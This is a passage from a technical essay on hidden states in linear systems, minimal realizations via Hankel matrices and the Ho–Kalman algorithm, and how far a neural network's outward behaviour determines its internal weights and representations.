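dx3/dt = 2x2 − 2x3

y = 0.5x3

The transfer function is again 1/((s + 1)(s + 3)). Let q = x1 + 2x2 − 0.5x3. Substituting the equations above gives dq/dt = 2q, because the −2u from the first equation cancels the 2u from twice the second. No input can affect q, so q does not contribute to the impulse response.

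But if x1 starts at 0.001 and everything else at zero, the output at t = 5 is about 1.5 with no input, and it then grows roughly sevenfold every second. No input could stop this growth once it had begun. Like the water in tank 3, q can have a value left over from before the record began or caused by a disturbance that didn't enter through the input. An experimenter who always lets the system settle before testing it would never suspect that q exists.

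### Systems that change with time

When a system's equations change with time, a correct input-output description can mislead even if the system has no hidden part. In the earlier example, x decays and z = e^(2t)x grows, yet both descriptions have the same impulse response. The difference matters if z is a physical quantity rather than just another label for x. For example, z could be a voltage read through a sensor that steadily loses sensitivity, and its growth could destroy the equipment while the output stayed small.

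Kalman wrote in 1963 that it was not clear what further conditions would make it possible to determine from the impulse response whether such a system is stable. Anderson and Moore later gave an answer in *New Results in Linear System Stability*. They slightly modified the usual input-output definition of stability, which requires bounded inputs to produce bounded outputs. They showed that, for *uniformly* controllable and observable systems, stability under the modified definition is equivalent to the state returning to zero when there is no input. Roughly, uniformity requires that the effect of inputs on the state and the effect of the state on outputs neither fade away nor grow without limit over time. The system with z fails this condition because its B grows like e^(2t) and its C shrinks like e^(−2t).

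### Similar systems under feedback

Engineers often measure a system so that they can control it with feedback, in which a controller reads the output and uses it to set the input. Two systems that start at rest and have exactly the same transfer function will behave identically with any controller connected to the same inputs and outputs. But measured descriptions are only approximate, and a small error can matter a great deal once a controller is attached.

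Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* (2008) includes a well-known example by Karl Åström. JuliaControl's software tutorial *When are two systems similar?* works through it with three transfer functions. In the table, the feedback rule is u = r − y, where r is the output the engineer wants.

| System | Transfer function | Output with a constant input of 1 | Output under feedback with r = 1 |
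| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | 100/(s + 1) | Levels off at 100 | Settles at 0.99 |
| P2 | 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²) | Levels off at 100 | Oscillates ever more widely |
| P3 | 100/(s − 1) | Grows without limit | Settles at 1.01 |

P1 and P3 differ completely when run freely. P1 obeys dy/dt = −y + 100u and P3 obeys dy/dt = y + 100u. With a constant input of 1, their outputs at t = 5 are about 99 and 14,741. Under feedback the equations become

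P1: dy/dt = −y + 100(r − y) = −101y + 100r

P3: dy/dt = y + 100(r − y) = −99y + 100r.

The controller contributes −100y, which is much larger in magnitude than the difference between −y and y, so both outputs settle near the target within a few hundredths of a second.

P2 is P1 with two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each, such as a slow motor or a filter might add. With a constant input of 1, the outputs of P1 and P2 never differ by more than 4.5 as they climb to 100. JuliaControl adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the response of P1, so it is very hard to tell from a plot which model fits better. A statistical test between the two exact formulas could probably separate them, but an engineer who had not thought of the lags would have no reason to run it.

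With feedback, P2 oscillates about seven times a second, and the swings grow roughly fourfold each second. At that frequency the lags delay the response by about half a cycle, so the controller's corrections reinforce the swings instead of opposing them. JuliaControl points out that weakening the controller, by multiplying the feedback by 0.2, makes P2 stable.

Control theorists have a measure of distance designed for this situation, the ν-gap, which runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.02 between P1 and P3 but 0.89 between P1 and P2. A controller that stabilises one system with a certain safety margin also stabilises every system whose ν-gap from the first is smaller than that margin.

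In *Small World Models* (2026), notes for a graduate seminar on feedback and learning, Ben Recht doubts that Åström's "pathological counterexample" points to a widespread problem in practice. He thinks most small robotics projects can manage without sophisticated methods for handling it, but he makes an exception for complex aerospace systems. He recommends building a model that includes the signals and disturbances the system will meet, and any delays between a command and the resulting action. But a month later, in *Reticulating Splines* (2026), he wrote that a model has to be perfect in exactly the right places, and that it is usually impossible to know those places in advance.

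Recht also explains why measuring a system while its controller is running may not help. Expensive robots always run with their low-level controllers on, for safety. Suppose the controller sets u = −y. Then dy/dt = −y + 100u and dy/dt = 9y + 110u both become dy/dt = −101y, so recordings of the two systems would be identical. With the controller off, y would decay to zero in the first system and grow exponentially in the second. An engineer who thought to add a varying target r to the input could tell them apart, because the equations would then contain 100r and 110r.

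### A controller that creates a hidden mode

Automatic tuning can also introduce an unintended cancellation. Sznaier and Bozdag (2025), in *Challenges in Model Agnostic Controller Learning for Unstable Systems*, studied the system x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), whose state grows by 10% per step when u is zero. They used a search program to find a controller that minimized the error between x and a target pulse, with no other criterion.

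Among linear controllers that keep every signal in the loop bounded, the lowest possible error score for a pulse of height 1 is 1.56. The program found a controller that scored 1.41, which looks better. This controller has a factor of z − 1.1 in its numerator, which cancels the same factor in the system's denominator. Changes in the target then no longer excite the growing mode, but any other disturbance to the control signal does. A single error of 0.01 in that signal leads to a tracking error of about 11 after a hundred steps. A small neural network trained as a controller had the same fault.

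Watching the control signal would not have revealed the problem, because it stays bounded while x grows. Adding noise to the target during the search did not help either, since the target cannot excite the mode. Adding noise to the control signal produced a safe controller, but its performance was 25% worse. For a second system, noise in the control signal was not enough, and disturbing the target made the control signal grow without limit. Whether noise exposes a problem during testing therefore depends on where it enters.

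### Can we ignore a part that does not affect the outputs?

Some people object that a part of the state with no effect on the outputs doesn't matter to anyone who cares only about outputs, and they say the same about the interiors of neural networks. The objection is correct for tank 2 in the four-tank example. It holds in general if the system is exactly linear, no noise disturbs it, and nobody adds a sensor or a connection.

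No physical device is linear at every scale. If the hidden part decays on its own, it may stay small enough for the linear equations to remain a good approximation. Engineers call a system detectable when every unobservable part decays in this way. A hidden part that grows must eventually reach a limit, as x2 did in the analog computer, and the output can then change abruptly with no earlier sign of trouble.

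Noise alone cannot make an unobservable part visible in the output as long as the system is exactly linear, but it will start an unstable part growing even if the operator never applies an input. Any noise that disturbs an observable but uncontrollable part does show up in the output.

New sensors change which parts of the system are observable. A gauge on tank 2 would read 1, 0.8, 0.64 after a pulse, which nobody could have predicted from the original gauge. In Example 8, no controller that reads only y can reliably stop the growth, because the growth does not appear in y. Measuring x1 makes the whole state observable, and since the input can drive all of it, a controller can then stabilise the system.

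A new connection can make the hidden part of a system affect an output it did not affect before. Suppose a plumber adds a pipe so that, at each step, a tenth of tank 2's water runs into tank 1 instead of onto the floor. Before the change, the original gauge read 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 after one pulse from rest. With the new pipe, it reads 1, 0.6, 0.38, 0.254. If tank 2 kept only 0.2 of its water at each step rather than 0.8, the new readings would be 1, 0.6, 0.32, 0.164. The old readings are the same in both cases, so even with a perfect record of them, the plumber could not predict which new readings would follow.

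## Constructing a state from behaviour alone

The plumber could not work out the contents of tank 2 from the gauge readings. But anyone with a full record of how a system responds to inputs can build a set of states that reproduces the record, without looking inside the system. The construction comes from work on finite machines in the 1950s and does not require the system to be linear.

### Pasts that share a future

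Suppose a system always starts from the same resting condition, and we know its output after every finite sequence of inputs. We call each such sequence a past. Two pasts are equivalent if the same later inputs always produce the same outputs after both. For the leaking tank, 8 litres poured one step ago and 16 litres poured two steps ago are equivalent pasts. In his 1968 lectures, Kalman took this definition of equivalence from Anil Nerode, who had published it ten years earlier, and defined each class of equivalent pasts as a state.

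The classes need a transition rule and an output rule. To find the next state when an input arrives, we take any past in the current class, add the input to the end, and see which class contains the longer past. To find the output, we take any past in the class and look up its recorded output. It doesn't matter which past we take. Two equivalent pasts stay equivalent after the same extra input, because that input and whatever follows it form one of the continuations we have already compared.

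Every state in the constructed system can be reached by some input, since every class contains at least one past. Any two states respond differently in some experiment, since otherwise they would be the same class. Kalman found it "rather surprising" that the abstract step is so easy. Computing the classes is harder, because there are infinitely many pasts and continuations to compare, and his lectures solve that problem only for linear systems.

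In a linear system, a future input adds the same amount to the output whatever the past inputs were. Two pasts are therefore equivalent exactly when they lead to the same later outputs with no further input.

### The Hankel matrix

Take a constant linear system with one input and one output, and suppose its impulse response begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. If the only past input was a unit pulse one step ago, the outputs from now on are 1, 1, 2 and so on. If the pulse came two steps ago, they are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Setting these out in rows gives the Hankel matrix:

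| Past | Output now | One step later | Two steps later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pulse one step ago | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pulse two steps ago | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pulse three steps ago | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The full matrix continues forever in both directions. Each entry depends only on the time between the pulse and the reading, so each row is the row above shifted one place to the left.

Any past input is a series of pulses, and the outputs that follow it are a sum of the matrix's rows, weighted by the sizes of the pulses. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent rows, so it is also how many numbers we need to keep about the past to predict the future, which is the number of state variables in a minimal realization. De Schutter credits this result to three independent discoveries in the mid-1960s, by B. L. Ho, by Leonard Silverman, and by Dante Youla and Plinio Tissi. The product of the observability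 and controllability matrices, which appeared in the proof of minimality, is a finite corner of the same matrix.

For the leaking tank, every row of the matrix is half the one above, so the rank is 1. For a system with the impulse response 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the top-left n-by-n corner has rank n for every n, so no finite list of state variables can produce that response. Leopold Kronecker proved in the nineteenth century that the rank is finite exactly when the corresponding power series is a ratio of polynomials. So the systems with finitely many state variables are the ones engineers had been describing with rational transfer functions.

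### The Ho–Kalman algorithm

The rank gives only the number of state variables. In 1965 Ho found a way to get the equations as well, and he and Kalman published it the following year. Here is how it works on the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8.

The 2-by-2 corner of the table has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), which are independent, so its rank is 2. In the 3-by-3 table the third row is the sum of the other two, so the rank is still 2. Two state variables should be enough.

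1. Let H be the 2-by-2 corner. Let H′ be the same corner of the table that starts one value later in the response, with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3).
2. Find invertible matrices P and Q such that PHQ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the first row of H from the second leaves (1, 1) and (0, 1), and subtracting the first column of that from the second leaves the identity. So P has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and Q has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1).
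3. Set A = PH′Q, which has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). Let B be the first column of PH, which is (1, 0), and C the first row of HQ, which is also (1, 0).

The recovered system is

x1(t+1) = x1(t) + x2(t) + u(t)

x2(t+1) = x1(t)

y(t) = x1(t).

A unit pulse from rest gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The second variable stores the previous value of the first.

The method works because H is the observability matrix times the controllability matrix, and H′ is the same product with A between the two factors. P and Q cancel those factors and leave A. Many other choices of P and Q would also work, and each gives the same system in different coordinates.

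When the corner is larger than the rank, like the 3-by-3 one, P and Q can only produce an identity block surrounded by zeros. The algorithm then keeps the entries of A, B and C that belong to that block.

### Finite records

Every real record is finite, but De Schutter gives a condition under which it still determines a minimal realization that is unique up to a change of coordinates. The rank of the table must stay the same when one row or one column is added, and each enlarged table must use all the data. The values 1, 1, 2, 3 already meet this condition, and the realization built from them correctly predicts the next two values in the record, 5 and 8.

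The condition does not guarantee that the next value will fit. Suppose the seventh value is 14 instead of 13. The smallest linear system that produces all seven values then has five state variables. Four are too few because, in a system with four, each value from the fifth onwards is a fixed weighted sum of the four before it. The four values before the seventh (2, 3, 5, 8) are the place-by-place sums of the four before the fifth (1, 1, 2, 3) and the four before the sixth (1, 2, 3, 5). The seventh value would therefore have to be the sum of the fifth and sixth, 5 + 8 = 13.

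### Noise and the singular value decomposition

Measurement noise disturbs the rank in the same way. If someone measures the fifth value as 5.01, the third row of the 3-by-3 table is no longer exactly the sum of the other two, and the rank rises to 3. With noise in every reading, a larger table will almost always have the largest rank its size allows, and an exact realization would use most of its state variables to reproduce the noise.

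The usual remedy is the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each scaled by a number called a singular value. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The singular values are 7.61, 0.39 and 0 for the exact 3-by-3 table, and 7.61, 0.39 and 0.003 with the faulty reading. In a method that De Schutter attributes to Sun-Yuan Kung, the engineer looks at how fast the singular values fall, keeps those that seem significant, sets the rest to zero and applies Ho's algorithm to the resulting matrix. Keeping two here gives a system with characteristic roots of about 1.618 and −0.621, compared with the exact values of 1.618 and −0.618.

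The truncated table is usually not quite a Hankel matrix, so the recovered system reproduces it only approximately. Deciding which singular values are significant also takes judgement, because a small one can belong to a real part of the system. For example, suppose a hose fills two tanks that keep 0.5 and 0.51 of their water, and a gauge shows the total. Both tanks are controllable and observable, but the singular values of the 2-by-2 table are 2.51 and 0.00004. A gauge error of a hundredth of a litre would be enough to hide the smaller value, and the engineer would conclude that there was only one tank.

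### Finite machines and formal languages

The 1963 paper compares its main theorem with one that Edward Moore published in 1956. Moore's machines have finitely many states. Each input symbol moves the machine from one state to another, and the state determines the output. Moore considered strongly connected machines, in which some input sequence leads from any state to any other. He proved that among all the machines that no single experiment can distinguish from a given one, exactly one has the fewest states, ignoring how the states are named. Kalman matched Moore's terms to his own as follows.

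| Moore | Kalman |
| --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable machines | Realizations of the same input-output relation |
| Strongly connected | Completely controllable |
| Indistinguishable states | States whose difference is unobservable |

A machine with four states, 0 to 3, counts the ones in a string of zeros and ones and goes back to 0 after 3. It displays only whether the count is even or odd. No experiment can distinguish state 0 from state 2 or state 1 from state 3, so merging each pair gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour, which has two states.

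The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved at the University of Chicago in 1957, applies the same idea to formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings of symbols, and a machine recognises it if it accepts the strings in the set and rejects all others. Rabin and Scott, who studied such machines at about the same time, treated them as "black boxes" with a finite number of internal states. Two strings are equivalent if no continuation added to both puts only one of them in the language. Myhill and Nerode showed that a finite machine can recognise the language if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent strings, and that the number of classes is the number of states in the smallest such machine.

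The strings with an even number of ones form a language with two classes. The language of strings in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's has infinitely many. Strings of a's of different lengths all belong to different classes, because one b completes a, two b's complete aa, and so on. No finite machine can recognise this language, since it would have to store an unlimited count.

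The Hankel matrix shows how the theorems are related. For a language, it has a row for every string and a column for every continuation, and an entry is 1 if the string followed by the continuation belongs to the language and 0 otherwise. The smallest machine has as many states as the matrix has different rows, while a minimal linear system has as many state variables as its matrix has linearly independent rows. The smallest machine is unique except for the names of its states, but a minimal linear system can be written in infinitely many coordinate systems. Researchers have built the same kind of matrix for language models, with a row for each prompt.

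Uniqueness depends on the kind of machine, however. A nondeterministic machine may have several possible moves for the same symbol, and it accepts an input if any sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. Two such machines can recognise the same language with the fewest possible states and still differ in more than the names of their states.

### Responses that fade

*Stability of input-output maps and their minimal realizations* (Petreczky, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) proves that a response has a stable realization exactly when it fades and its Hankel matrix has finite rank. The system recovered from 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 has a Hankel matrix of finite rank, but no stable realization exists because its response grows without limit. The response 1, 1/2, 1/3, … has none either, because its Hankel matrix has infinite rank even though the response fades.

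Their theorem covers more than Kalman's constant linear systems. The basic case is x(t+1) = A(u(t))x(t) with output y(t) = Cx(t), where the input selects which matrix multiplies the state. Such a system has a stable realization if and only if the Hankel rank is finite and the outputs shrink to zero *uniformly*, meaning that a single bound that shrinks to zero holds for all input sequences. The outputs then shrink at least exponentially, and any exponential rate that holds for them also holds for the state of every minimal realization. The outputs of a finite-dimensional system of this kind therefore cannot shrink as slowly as 1/t.

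Uniformity matters because a system's state can decay to zero under every constant input and still grow when the input alternates. Suppose input a replaces x1 with twice x2 and sets x2 to zero, while input b replaces x2 with twice x1 and sets x1 to zero. Repeating either input brings the state to zero in two steps. But if the state starts at (1, 1), applying a, then b, then a takes it to (2, 0), (0, 4) and (8, 0).

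The proof uses two properties of a minimal realization. A few past input sequences produce enough states to serve as coordinates, and a few future input sequences are enough to determine a state from its outputs. We can therefore calculate the effect of any input sequence on the state from a fixed number of output values. If those values all shrink, the effect on the state shrinks too.

This rules out a hidden growing mode in any minimal realization of a uniformly fading response, but the physical system may not be minimal, so it could still have one.

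### What the constructed state represents

Kalman wrote in 1963 that going from the impulse response to the state equations brings us closer to "physical reality", because an engineer can build what the equations describe. But being able to build a system with the same response as the original is not evidence that the original was built the same way.

At least three different systems fit the response 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. One is a device that stores its last two outputs and adds them. Another is a colony of rabbits in which each adult pair produces a young pair every month, young pairs mature in a month, and the output is the number of adult pairs. The equations are the same as the device's, but x2 is now the number of young pairs. A third has two parts that do not interact:

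p(t+1) = 1.618p(t) + u(t)

q(t+1) = −0.618q(t) + u(t)

y(t) = 0.724p(t) + 0.276q(t).

Apart from rounding, this is the recovered system in other coordinates. No input-output experiment that starts from rest can show which of the three systems produced the record.

Tether's *Construction of Minimal Linear State-Variable Models from Finite Input-Output Data* (1970) gives an algorithm for building a minimal linear model of an unknown system, even if that system is nonlinear or has infinitely many state variables. The model reproduces the system's transient response, but its state variables need not correspond to anything in the system. Petreczky and colleagues similarly say that models obtained from data capture at best the true input-output behaviour and so "cannot be identified with the true system itself".

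The state of the physical system still determines the constructed state, although the reverse may not hold. Suppose two pasts belong to different classes, so that some continuation gives different outputs after them. If the physical system started from the same condition both times, the two pasts must leave it in different states, because a single state could not produce both outputs. In a linear system, each constructed variable is a weighted sum of the physical ones. For the four tanks, the constructed variable is the water in tank 1, or a multiple of it.

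Any system that behaves this way must somewhere store the information that the constructed state contains. The record does not show where or in what form the system stores it, or what else the system stores.

### Willems's objection to inputs and outputs

So far we have assumed that we know which signals are inputs and which are outputs. Willems (1987), in *Paradigms and Puzzles in Modelling Dynamical Systems*, objected that control theory takes this division for granted when it may not be natural. Kalman's axioms make the same assumption, since they begin with a set of admissible inputs.

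One of Willems's examples is an electrical network with another component connected across its terminals. The voltage and current where they meet have to satisfy the equations of both, and it isn't clear that either signal is the input. In Kalman's circuit, the voltage is the input only because Kalman attached a voltage source. With a current source, the current would be the input and the voltage the output. Another example is a damper attached to a machine. Willems doubted that it is sensible to describe the damper in control theory's terms, as a controller that measures the machine's motion and responds with a force.

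He proposed defining a system by a set of times, a set of values the signals can take, and the set of signals over time that the system's laws allow. He called this last set the system's *behaviour*. An input is then a signal that the laws leave free, and the behaviour determines which signals are free. For a resistor, the behaviour is every pair of voltage and current histories that obeys Ohm's law, and either the voltage or the current can be treated as free.

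In this framework the state is a *latent variable*, which a modeller introduces to make the laws easier to write. Other examples in the lecture are the currents inside a circuit, the price an economist uses to relate supply and demand, and the intelligence a psychologist uses to explain test scores. The state differs from other latent variables in its connection with memory. If two allowed histories pass through the same state at the same moment, the past of one followed by the future of the other is also allowed. This is the screening-off condition again, stated without reference to inputs.

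A behaviour includes every history the laws allow, whatever the starting state, so it reflects tank 3, which the impulse response leaves out. With the hose off, the gauge can read 10 and then 3.8 if there are four tanks, but it must read 10 and then 5 if there is a single tank that keeps half its water.

The objection is strongest for physical parts that act on each other, such as circuits and machines. In a computer program the direction is usually clear, since the program computes its output from its input. But the division between input and output can still depend on where we draw the system's boundary. When a language model generates text, each token is an output at one step and an input at the next, so a model running on its own has only the random choice of tokens as a free input.

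## How much of a neural network's interior its behaviour determines

The behaviour of a minimal linear system determines its interior only up to a change of coordinates, because one can always mix the state variables and unmix them again before the output. A nonlinear function between these two steps usually stops them from cancelling out, so behaviour can determine every weight of a neural network, apart from the order of the units and some signs. Mathematicians proved this in the early 1990s for networks that meet certain conditions. Large trained networks break most of these conditions, and experiments have found quite different interiors in networks that behave similarly.

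### Networks with one hidden layer

Take a network with one input x, one output y and n units in a hidden layer between them:

y = d + v1 tanh(w1x + c1) + … + vn tanh(wnx + cn).

The function tanh, a common choice at the time, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Reordering the units obviously leaves y unchanged. So does flipping the signs of all three of a unit's numbers, v, w and c, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

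Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if a tanh network with one hidden layer is irreducible, the only changes to its parameters that preserve its function are reordering hidden units and reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its weights. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) explains that a network is reducible exactly when one with fewer hidden units computes the same function, as in Kalman's work. This happens if a unit's outgoing weights are zero, if its incoming weights are zero, or if two units have the same incoming weights and bias, possibly with all the signs reversed. For example, if two units both compute tanh(x), their weighted sum is 3 tanh(x) when the outgoing weights are 1 and 2, 5 and −2, or any other pair that adds to 3.

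The function y = v1 tanh(w1x) + v2 tanh(w2x) shows why tanh makes such a difference. Without tanh, y would be (v1w1 + v2w2)x, and experiments could determine only the slope. But tanh(z) has the infinite series z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − …, so the coefficients of x, x³, x⁵ and x⁷ in y determine v1w1 + v2w2, v1w1³ + v2w2³, and the same sums with fifth and seventh powers. For tanh(x) + tanh(2x), these sums are 3, 9, 33 and 129.

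This sequence has the form of an impulse response. Its Hankel matrix has rank 2, so there are two hidden units. Each value from the third onwards is five times the previous one minus four times the one before that. Ho's algorithm gives a system with characteristic roots 1 and 4, which are the squares of the two incoming weights. *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks* (Helmke and Williamson, 1992) used a similar connection between realization theory and networks with one hidden layer to determine when the weights are unique.

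### Recurrent and deep networks

In the notation of the tank's equations, a recurrent network with tanh units is

x(t+1) = tanh(Ax(t) + Bu(t))

y(t) = Cx(t)

Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag proved a uniqueness theorem for the continuous-time version in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993). If two such networks always produce the same outputs from the same inputs, then under weak conditions they have the same number of units and the same weights, up to reordering and sign flips. *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* extended the result to networks that move in steps, and described it as "totally different from what happens in linear systems theory".

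In a tanh network, an invertible matrix T gives a valid change of coordinates only if tanh(Tx) = T tanh(x) for every x. Replacing x1 with x1 + x2 violates this condition. When both are 1, tanh(x1 + x2) is 0.96, but tanh(x1) + tanh(x2) is 1.52. Only reorderings and sign flips of the units satisfy it. There are n! orders and 2^n choices of sign for n units, so the behaviour of a network with three tanh units leaves 6 × 8 = 48 possible sets of weights, while the behaviour of a linear system with three state variables leaves infinitely many.

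The discrete-time theorem has several conditions:

- The network starts with every unit at zero, and we know its response to every input sequence.
- The activation function is smooth and odd, like tanh, with a nonzero slope at zero. Infinitely many of its derivatives at zero are nonzero, which rules out polynomials, and it flattens out for large inputs.
- Every unit receives some input directly, and no two units have equal or opposite input weights.
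- Every unit contributes directly to some output.
- The linear system that remains when we remove tanh is controllable.

Weights chosen at random satisfy the last three conditions with probability one. The proof starts by applying a single input u to the network at rest, which gives the output C tanh(Bu). This is the output of a network with one hidden layer, so it determines B and C. Longer input sequences then determine A.

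Albertini and Dai Pra, in *Recurrent Neural Networks*, relaxed the condition about outputs. Under suitable conditions on the activation function and B, a recurrent network is minimal if every unit has a chain of nonzero weights leading to an output. We can delete any unit without such a chain. This leaves less room for unobservable parts than Kalman's theorem does. Suppose two tanks each keep half their water at every step and a gauge shows the total. The difference between their levels is unobservable. If we now apply tanh to each level at every step and give the tanks input weights of 1 and 2, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) still give the same reading at first, but after an input of 1 the readings are 1.87 and 1.75, so we can distinguish the two states.

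The outputs of even a minimal network may not determine its initial state. Albertini and Dai Pra point out that if A is zero, the network's state after one step no longer depends on its initial state. If the network has two units, only the first output depends on their starting values, and that single weighted sum isn't enough to recover both.

In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel (1993) proved for networks of any depth that, aside from technicalities, the outputs for all inputs determine the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and all the weights. Their proof allows inputs to be complex numbers, for which tanh becomes infinite at evenly spaced points. For a unit tanh(wx + c), these points are π/|w| apart, so their spacing gives the size of w. The infinite points of later layers cluster around those of earlier layers, and the number of levels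 of clustering gives the depth.

### Why large trained networks break these conditions

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. It is neither odd nor smooth. If we multiply a ReLU's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the output stays the same, so even a single ReLU has infinitely many equivalent sets of weights.

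Large networks also have far more units than their tasks require. Training is unlikely to produce two exactly identical units, but nearly identical ones cause much the same problem. For example, tanh(x) + tanh(1.01x) never differs from 2 tanh(1.005x) by more than 0.00002. By Sussmann's theorem these are different functions, but an experimenter who reads the output to four decimal places would usually find no difference. The theorems assume that we know the exact output for every possible input, which nobody does for a language model.

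Parts of a transformer allow the same changes of coordinates as a linear system. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. A head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position, and another called a key at each earlier position. It multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds the results. These sums determine how much weight each earlier position gets. A query of (2, 1) and a key of (3, 4) give 10. If we double the first entry of every query and halve the first entry of every key, we get (4, 1) and (1.5, 4), which also give 10. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) shows that any invertible linear change to the queries leaves the sums the same, provided the keys undergo a compensating change. The values that a head copies from earlier positions can also be changed in this way if the parameters applied to them are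 changed to compensate.

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads whose queries and values each contain 64 numbers, so these changes of coordinates alone give about 1.2 million independent ways to adjust its weights without affecting any output.

Some newer models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that we can still scale all the queries up and the keys down, but the rotations generally prevent us from mixing their entries arbitrarily. The rotations don't restrict the values. For one common form of attention without these rotations, *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that weights computing the same function differ only by changes of coordinates and reorderings. The proof covers a single attention operation and assumes that the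 relevant matrices have full rank and that the heads attend differently. For deep networks with nonlinear attention, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) calls the question open.

A result much like Kalman's does hold for the final layer of the network. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that if two models behave identically, an invertible matrix and a constant shift turn the final-layer activations of one into those of the other. This holds because a language model computes its logits linearly, by multiplying its final-layer activations by a matrix. Like Kalman's result, it needs assumptions that rule out degenerate cases. No similar result follows for earlier layers.

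### One function, many internal representations

None of these changes affects which positions a head attends to. But a change of coordinates can alter the distances and angles between activations, which researchers who study activations directly often treat as meaningful. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much the interior of a two-layer linear network, y = W2W1x with hidden activations h = W1x, can vary without changing the network's behaviour. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, which makes an exact analysis possible.

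Suppose a network has to copy the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) to its output. If W1 and W2 both leave their inputs unchanged, the two hidden vectors are at right angles. Now let W1 have rows (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.1), and let W2 have rows (1, −9) and (0, 10). The hidden vectors become (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), which point in almost the same direction, but the outputs still match the inputs exactly. Someone who looked only at the hidden layer might conclude that the second network treats the two inputs as nearly the same.

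Braun and colleagues found equations for every pair of matrices that minimises the training error and divided these solutions into four types. In the table, "size" means the sum of the squared entries.

| Solution | What it minimises besides the training error | Similarities between hidden vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The size of the overall map, W2W1 | Almost arbitrary |
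| Minimum representation-norm | The size of the hidden activations and of W2 | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | The size of W1 and W2 | Fixed by the training data |

For a task that placed items in a hierarchy, researchers chose a general solution whose hidden vectors formed the shape of an elephant when plotted as points. In the two more restricted types of solution, the hidden vectors can still rotate together, so each unit's activation remains arbitrary, but the angles between the vectors don't change.

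This freedom causes problems for several common methods. For example, researchers often test whether two networks work alike by using linear regression to predict one's activations from the other's. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, the success of these predictions depended mainly on the networks' types of solution and much less on whether they computed the same function. Least-squares solutions can carry information that the task doesn't need, so their hidden layers are useful for predicting other networks' activations but are hard to predict from them.

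Representational similarity analysis compares networks by the pattern of similarities among their hidden vectors. When the simulation moved at random among least-squares solutions, the scores fluctuated even though the function stayed the same. The scores were steady for the two restricted types, but a minimum-weight solution still didn't fully match a minimum-representation solution of the same function. A linear decoder trained to read the hidden layer at the start soon failed as the weights drifted. Neuroscientists have observed a similar drift in brains while behaviour stays stable, and Braun and colleagues note that such drift need not mean that function has changed.

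Noise in the weights can distinguish solutions that are otherwise equivalent. Noise in the inputs affects the error only through the product W2W1, so it has the same effect on both copying networks. For small weight noise of equal strength in both matrices, the added error is proportional to the size of the hidden activations plus the size of W2. This sum is 4 for the plain copying network and about 184 for the other, whose large readout weights amplify any disturbance. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the expected error under weight noise. Good performance on new data does not restrict the hidden layer in this way.

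Nonlinear networks showed the same pattern. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its activations formed a picture of two elephants. It still gave each training image the same label as before, though its exact outputs could have changed. Adding duplicate units, units with no outgoing weight and similar redundancies also altered the similarities, without changing any output on the training data. Most of these additions made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

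Their analysis covers which solutions exist but not which ones training finds. The digit network started from small random weights and learned similarities that reflected the task. If training always had this result, the extra freedom might matter little in practice.

### Two systems with the same outputs and different wiring

A change of representation can leave a network's wiring unchanged. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two systems with identical input-output behaviour but different wiring. Each has four units that are either on or off.

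In the recurrent system, each unit turns on if an odd number of the other three are on. Noise sometimes reverses the result, so the four units follow this rule 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The other system is a chain in which the first unit is on or off with equal probability and each later unit copies the one before it correctly 69.7% of the time. In each system, an experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 of the recurrent system or unit 3 of the chain.

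If "on" is written as −1 and "off" as +1, each unit in the recurrent system is the product of the other three, times noise. After two steps, the starting value of unit 1 appears three times in the product for unit 1, while each of the others appears twice and cancels, so the output is the input times noise. The chain's output is also the input times noise, and He and colleagues chose the copying reliability to make the noise equally strong, so the outputs match. In both systems the output equals the input 57.8% of the time, whatever the other units' starting values.

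They compared the systems using integrated information, or φ, which a contested theory identifies with consciousness. Roughly, φ measures how much of a system's influence on its own past and future states would be lost if the system were cut into parts in the least damaging way. Nothing feeds into the first unit of the chain, so cutting its incoming connections does no damage and φ is 0. For the recurrent system, φ is 0.28 bits. The researchers took no position on the theory, but wanted a quantity that depends on mechanism and is hard to measure.

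At this delay, no one can distinguish the systems by their inputs and outputs alone, however many trials they run. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, recording one interior unit takes about 17 trials on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the right system, and recording all four units takes about four.

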